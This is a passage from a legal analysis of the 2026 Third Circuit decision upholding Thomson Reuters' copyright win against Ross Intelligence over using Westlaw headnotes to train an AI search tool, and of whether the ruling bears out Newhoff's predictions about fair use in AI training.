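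In *Kadrey*, the lack of market evidence counted against the authors rather than the AI company, as it had in *Ross*. Meta had presented its own evidence, and Chhabria concluded that without dilution evidence from the authors, the market factor "can only favor Meta" (quoted in Sookman, 2025).

This is a problem for Newhoff's test of whether an AI product promotes authorship. When he repeated the test in July, he cited the "slop" already on Amazon and Spotify as a sign that much AI output doesn't promote authorship, but he doubted that courts could gather enough facts to judge a particular tool. He proposed that courts presume against fair use where the output is machine-made and so mostly outside copyright. Neither judge went that far, and Chhabria insisted that courts must decide on the evidence before them, however worried they are about the technology.

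## What did the appeal court decide in 2026, and does it bear out Newhoff's reading?

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware, upheld Bibas's ruling. It was the first US appeals court to decide whether AI training was fair use. The judges were more cautious than Bibas about originality but harder on Ross over fair use, finding that three of the four factors favored Thomson Reuters, while Bibas had found two. The decision supports much of what Newhoff wrote in February 2025 about purpose and market harm. It is less informative about the generative AI lawsuits he had in mind, because the court stressed that Ross's tool was not generative.

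### An appeal before the trial

In US federal courts, a party can normally appeal only after a final judgment. An exception allows an early appeal on an important legal question that reasonable judges might answer differently, if both the trial judge and the appeals court agree. Thomson Reuters argued in April 2025 that it was too early for one. On 23 May Bibas said he was still confident in his ruling but thought an early appeal would help resolve the case more efficiently, according to Law360's *Thompson Reuters Centre GmbH, et al v. Ross Intelligence Inc*.

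The trial judge asked the Third Circuit to decide whether the headnotes and the Key Number System are original as a matter of law, and whether Ross's use of the headnotes was fair. *Third Circuit sets oral argument on June 11 for 1st appeal* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) noted that he called both questions "hard under existing precedent". The Third Circuit took the case in June 2025.

Bibas is a Third Circuit judge, so three of his colleagues reviewed his ruling. Ross contested less than it could have. Montgomery-Reeves wrote in the court's opinion that Ross no longer disputed that LegalEase and a subcontractor, Morae Global, had copied headnotes, or that Ross was responsible for what they did. Ross also never argued in its briefs that the Key Number System was unoriginal, so it lost the right to raise the point.

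### What each side argued

Ross asked the court whether anyone can own a short quotation or paraphrase of a judge's holding, and whether fair use covers internal training material for a search engine that shows its users nothing infringing (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*). Ross had also stressed that it took only 0.076% of the headnotes. It warned that future AI innovation depended on its winning (Speight, 2025, *Third Circ grants first ‘fair use’ AI and copyright appeal*).

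Thomson Reuters answered that its editors make creative choices about wording and context, so the headnotes "easily pass the bar" for copyright. It needed the ruling upheld, but it asked the judges for a narrow decision that would not settle the question that had made the case famous. "This is not a generative AI case," its lawyers wrote, as quoted in Practice Source's *Thomson Reuters blasts appeal in dispute over Westlaw copying*.

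Two months before the hearing, the Third Circuit gave Ross a new argument. *ASTM v. UpCodes* (April 2026) concerned an online database of building codes that had republished a standards organisation's copyrighted technical standards word for word. Governments had incorporated those standards into their building codes. The court held that UpCodes had probably shown fair use, because publishing "only what the law is" served a distinct purpose, according to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. Ross's lawyer opened the hearing on 11 June by asking the judges to reverse Bibas summarily because of *UpCodes*. He said Bibas's fair-use ruling called into question "the core technology of the AI revolution", according to the Third Circuit's transcript (2026).

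*UpCodes* was never a very close match for this case. A standard that a city adopts becomes part of the law, and nobody can read that law without it, whereas a headnote is a private editor's description of the law, and Ross already had about ten million opinions to search. Sterne Kessler added that *UpCodes* had depended on the standards organisation's failure to prove that it was losing its market, while Thomson Reuters seemed to have more concrete evidence of harm. Ross's lawyer also conceded that "at some level" the two products were the same to a user, and struggled to explain why that did not defeat fair use.

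### Originality and merger

The court held that the 2,243 headnotes were original because their editors had to choose which legal issue to cover, which facts and reasoning to include, and how to put the point accurately and briefly. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) quotes the court's conclusion that these choices show the minimal "creative spark" copyright requires.

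This argument is more conventional than Bibas's comparison with a sculptor, and it protects less. Bibas thought that even a headnote copied verbatim from an opinion could be original. The AI governance writer Brinsa (2026) points out in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* that the Third Circuit expressly left that question open because none of the 2,243 headnotes was a verbatim copy. A publisher that mostly selects extracts from public documents therefore cannot count on the appeal ruling.

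Merger is the more difficult issue. Under this rule, if an idea can be expressed in only a few ways, copyright does not protect the wording, since owning the wording would amount to owning the idea. Thomson Reuters's guidelines for its editors lend some support to applying merger here, because a headnote that has to be short, accurate and close to the court's language leaves little room for choice. Dave Hansen of the Authors Alliance wrote in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the panel got merger "spectacularly wrong".

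Hansen's objection is strongest for a bare rule, such as the rule that the copier has to prove fair use, because there are only a few ways to write it. But Bibas had counted only headnotes whose wording differed clearly from the opinion's, so each point could be written in at least two ways, the judge's and the editor's. Two may still be "few", but Ross could have freely used the judge's version.

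### Fair use on appeal

In assessing the purpose of Ross's use, the court accepted that using headnotes for training "arguably presents a slight degree of difference in use" (quoted by TechSpot). It then considered what the training was for. Westlaw uses headnotes to help researchers find relevant law, and Ross used them to build a platform that does the same. The judges called this "minimally transformative" at best. They described the purpose as broadly as Bibas had and reached the same result.

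The Third Circuit also addressed Google Books, which Sag had criticised Bibas for leaving out. According to Brinsa, the court reasoned that Google's search tool had a different purpose from reading and could lead people to buy the books, whereas Ross sent nobody to Westlaw and hoped to replace it. Sag had suggested that direct competition might be the real difference between the cases.

The court held that the software cases on intermediate copying had allowed copying that was necessary to reach unprotected functional elements and to make programs work together. Ross could have written its training questions from free opinions, but used headnotes because that was quicker. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," the court wrote. The lack of necessity was the stronger of Bibas's two reasons for not applying those cases.

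In a footnote, the court wrote that Ross's conduct counted against it, to whatever extent good faith still matters in fair use. Ross had tried to get into Westlaw with the credentials of a law firm that had invested in Ross, after learning that doing so broke Westlaw's terms. One employee posed as a lawyer in solo practice to ask about an account, and another used a student account without revealing that he worked for a competitor. Authors whose books were taken from pirate websites may well cite that footnote.

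**The nature of the work** slightly favoured Ross, as it had before Bibas, because the headnotes were published and largely factual.

The two rulings differ on **the amount copied**. Bibas had decided this factor in Ross's favor because its users never saw a headnote. The Third Circuit instead asked whether Ross had taken more than it needed, and found that it had, because the opinions were freely available and Ross had no transformative purpose. The tiny percentage copied did not help Ross, because the court regarded each headnote as a complete work.

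This approach avoids the inconsistency that the Authors Alliance found in Bibas's treatment of copies that users never saw, but in the copyright owner's favour. It also makes the amount a defendant may copy depend heavily on the purpose. A defendant whose use is not transformative will struggle to justify copying anything, while one with a new purpose can still argue that it needed whole works.

**Market harm** also counted against Ross, according to Brinsa, because the company wanted legal researchers to use its tool instead of Westlaw. Bibas had also found harm to what the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) described as the derivative market for data to train AI tools. Direct substitution is enough to decide the factor without this second kind of harm. That matters for other plaintiffs because the two California judges had rejected lost training fees as a form of harm. According to the appeal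 opinion, Thomson Reuters used its headnotes to train its own AI search function, WestSearch Plus. The headnotes were evidently useful as training data, but this doesn't show that Thomson Reuters would ever have licensed them to anyone else.

Ross's appeal to the public interest failed again, as did its warning that a ruling against it would hold back AI.

### How far does the ruling reach?

Montgomery-Reeves wrote that the dispute was "no more than an ordinary copyright case", though it appeared to concern the future of legal AI. Like Bibas, she noted that Ross's tool was not generative.

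Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, gave the copyright owners' reading in the title *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. The Authors Alliance thought the decision did "a disservice to fair use". Both groups therefore treat the decision as important beyond Westlaw, though only the Copyright Alliance welcomes it. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, copyright lawyers expected the parties in pending AI cases to test the decision's reasoning almost immediately.

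Madigan's warning is fair for some products. If a court looks past the training to what the finished product is for, a company that trains on songs to sell songs has a problem, and arguing that the recordings were only an intermediate step won't help it much. The warning is much weaker for a general assistant. Alsup and Chhabria both thought that such a product had a very different purpose from the books it was trained on, and the Third Circuit's method does not rule that out. Developers of language models can also make a better case for necessity than Ross, which had a free alternative in its own database. Brinsa wrote that "methods travel further than holdings", even though the decision is not a ruling on ChatGPT.

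The decision binds later Third Circuit panels and the federal trial courts in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands. Judges elsewhere may follow it but don't have to. *Bartz* and *Kadrey* were decided in California, and the main lawsuits against OpenAI are in New York, where the Second Circuit's precedents apply, including *Google Books* and *TVEyes*. But many technology companies are incorporated in Delaware, so future plaintiffs who like this ruling could sue them there.

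### The Justice Department and the Supreme Court

In 2026 the US Justice Department filed a statement supporting fair use in the OpenAI litigation, and Ross drew the Third Circuit's attention to it. Thomson Reuters replied that the statement did not support Ross's defence, as Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross* reported. That was an easy position to take because Thomson Reuters had already insisted that this was not a generative AI case. The government could consider a chatbot's training fair without thinking the same of a search tool built to replace the service it copied. Such a statement does not bind any court, and Ross lost.

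The government's view could matter more at the next stage. Ross announced within days of the ruling that it would go to the Supreme Court, according to PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence reportedly plans to ask the Supreme Court to review* (2026). The Supreme Court often asks the Solicitor General, who represents the government there, whether to take a case.

Ross first sought a rehearing by the full Third Circuit. On 7 October it asked for three more weeks, until 3 November, to prepare its petition, according to PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence tells the Third Circuit it will petition for rehearing* (2026). It then argued that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question", as quoted in Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*. The court denied the petition on 2 December, and Ross's lawyers say they will now petition the Supreme Court, according to Faisal's *AI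 Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court* (2026). The justices accept only a small share of such petitions. If they take this one, it would be their first case on whether AI training is fair use.

### Newhoff's reading after the appeal

Newhoff argued in February 2025 that a use with the same purpose as the original will often also replace it in the market. The Third Circuit's analysis closely follows that pattern. He also doubted that the words "not generative" would necessarily help AI companies. The court did use those words, but it ruled against Ross mainly because Ross shared Westlaw's purpose, had no need to copy and wanted Westlaw's customers. Those reasons would apply equally to a generative tool. Newhoff found the record labels' argument about purpose strong in their suit against Udio, and the labels can now cite an appeals court decision.

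His prediction about the amount copied also looks stronger now. He had written that the two factors Thomson Reuters lost would "surely go to plaintiffs" in the generative AI cases. The obvious difficulty was Bibas's focus on what users saw, a test the Third Circuit has dropped. But Alsup gave the factor on the amount copied to Anthropic because he thought copying whole books was reasonably necessary for a transformative use, and a judge could reach the same result under the Third Circuit's approach.

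The ruling gives less support to Newhoff's larger argument that fair use should not cover machines that replace human authors. Ross's tool did not generate text, and Thomson Reuters won as a business defending its market against a rival. In July 2025, Newhoff urged courts to "embrace the novelty" of generative AI and to presume against fair use where the output is machine-made. The Third Circuit ruled for the copyright owner by treating the technology as nothing new. This gives Newhoff a useful precedent but does not support the special presumption he proposed.
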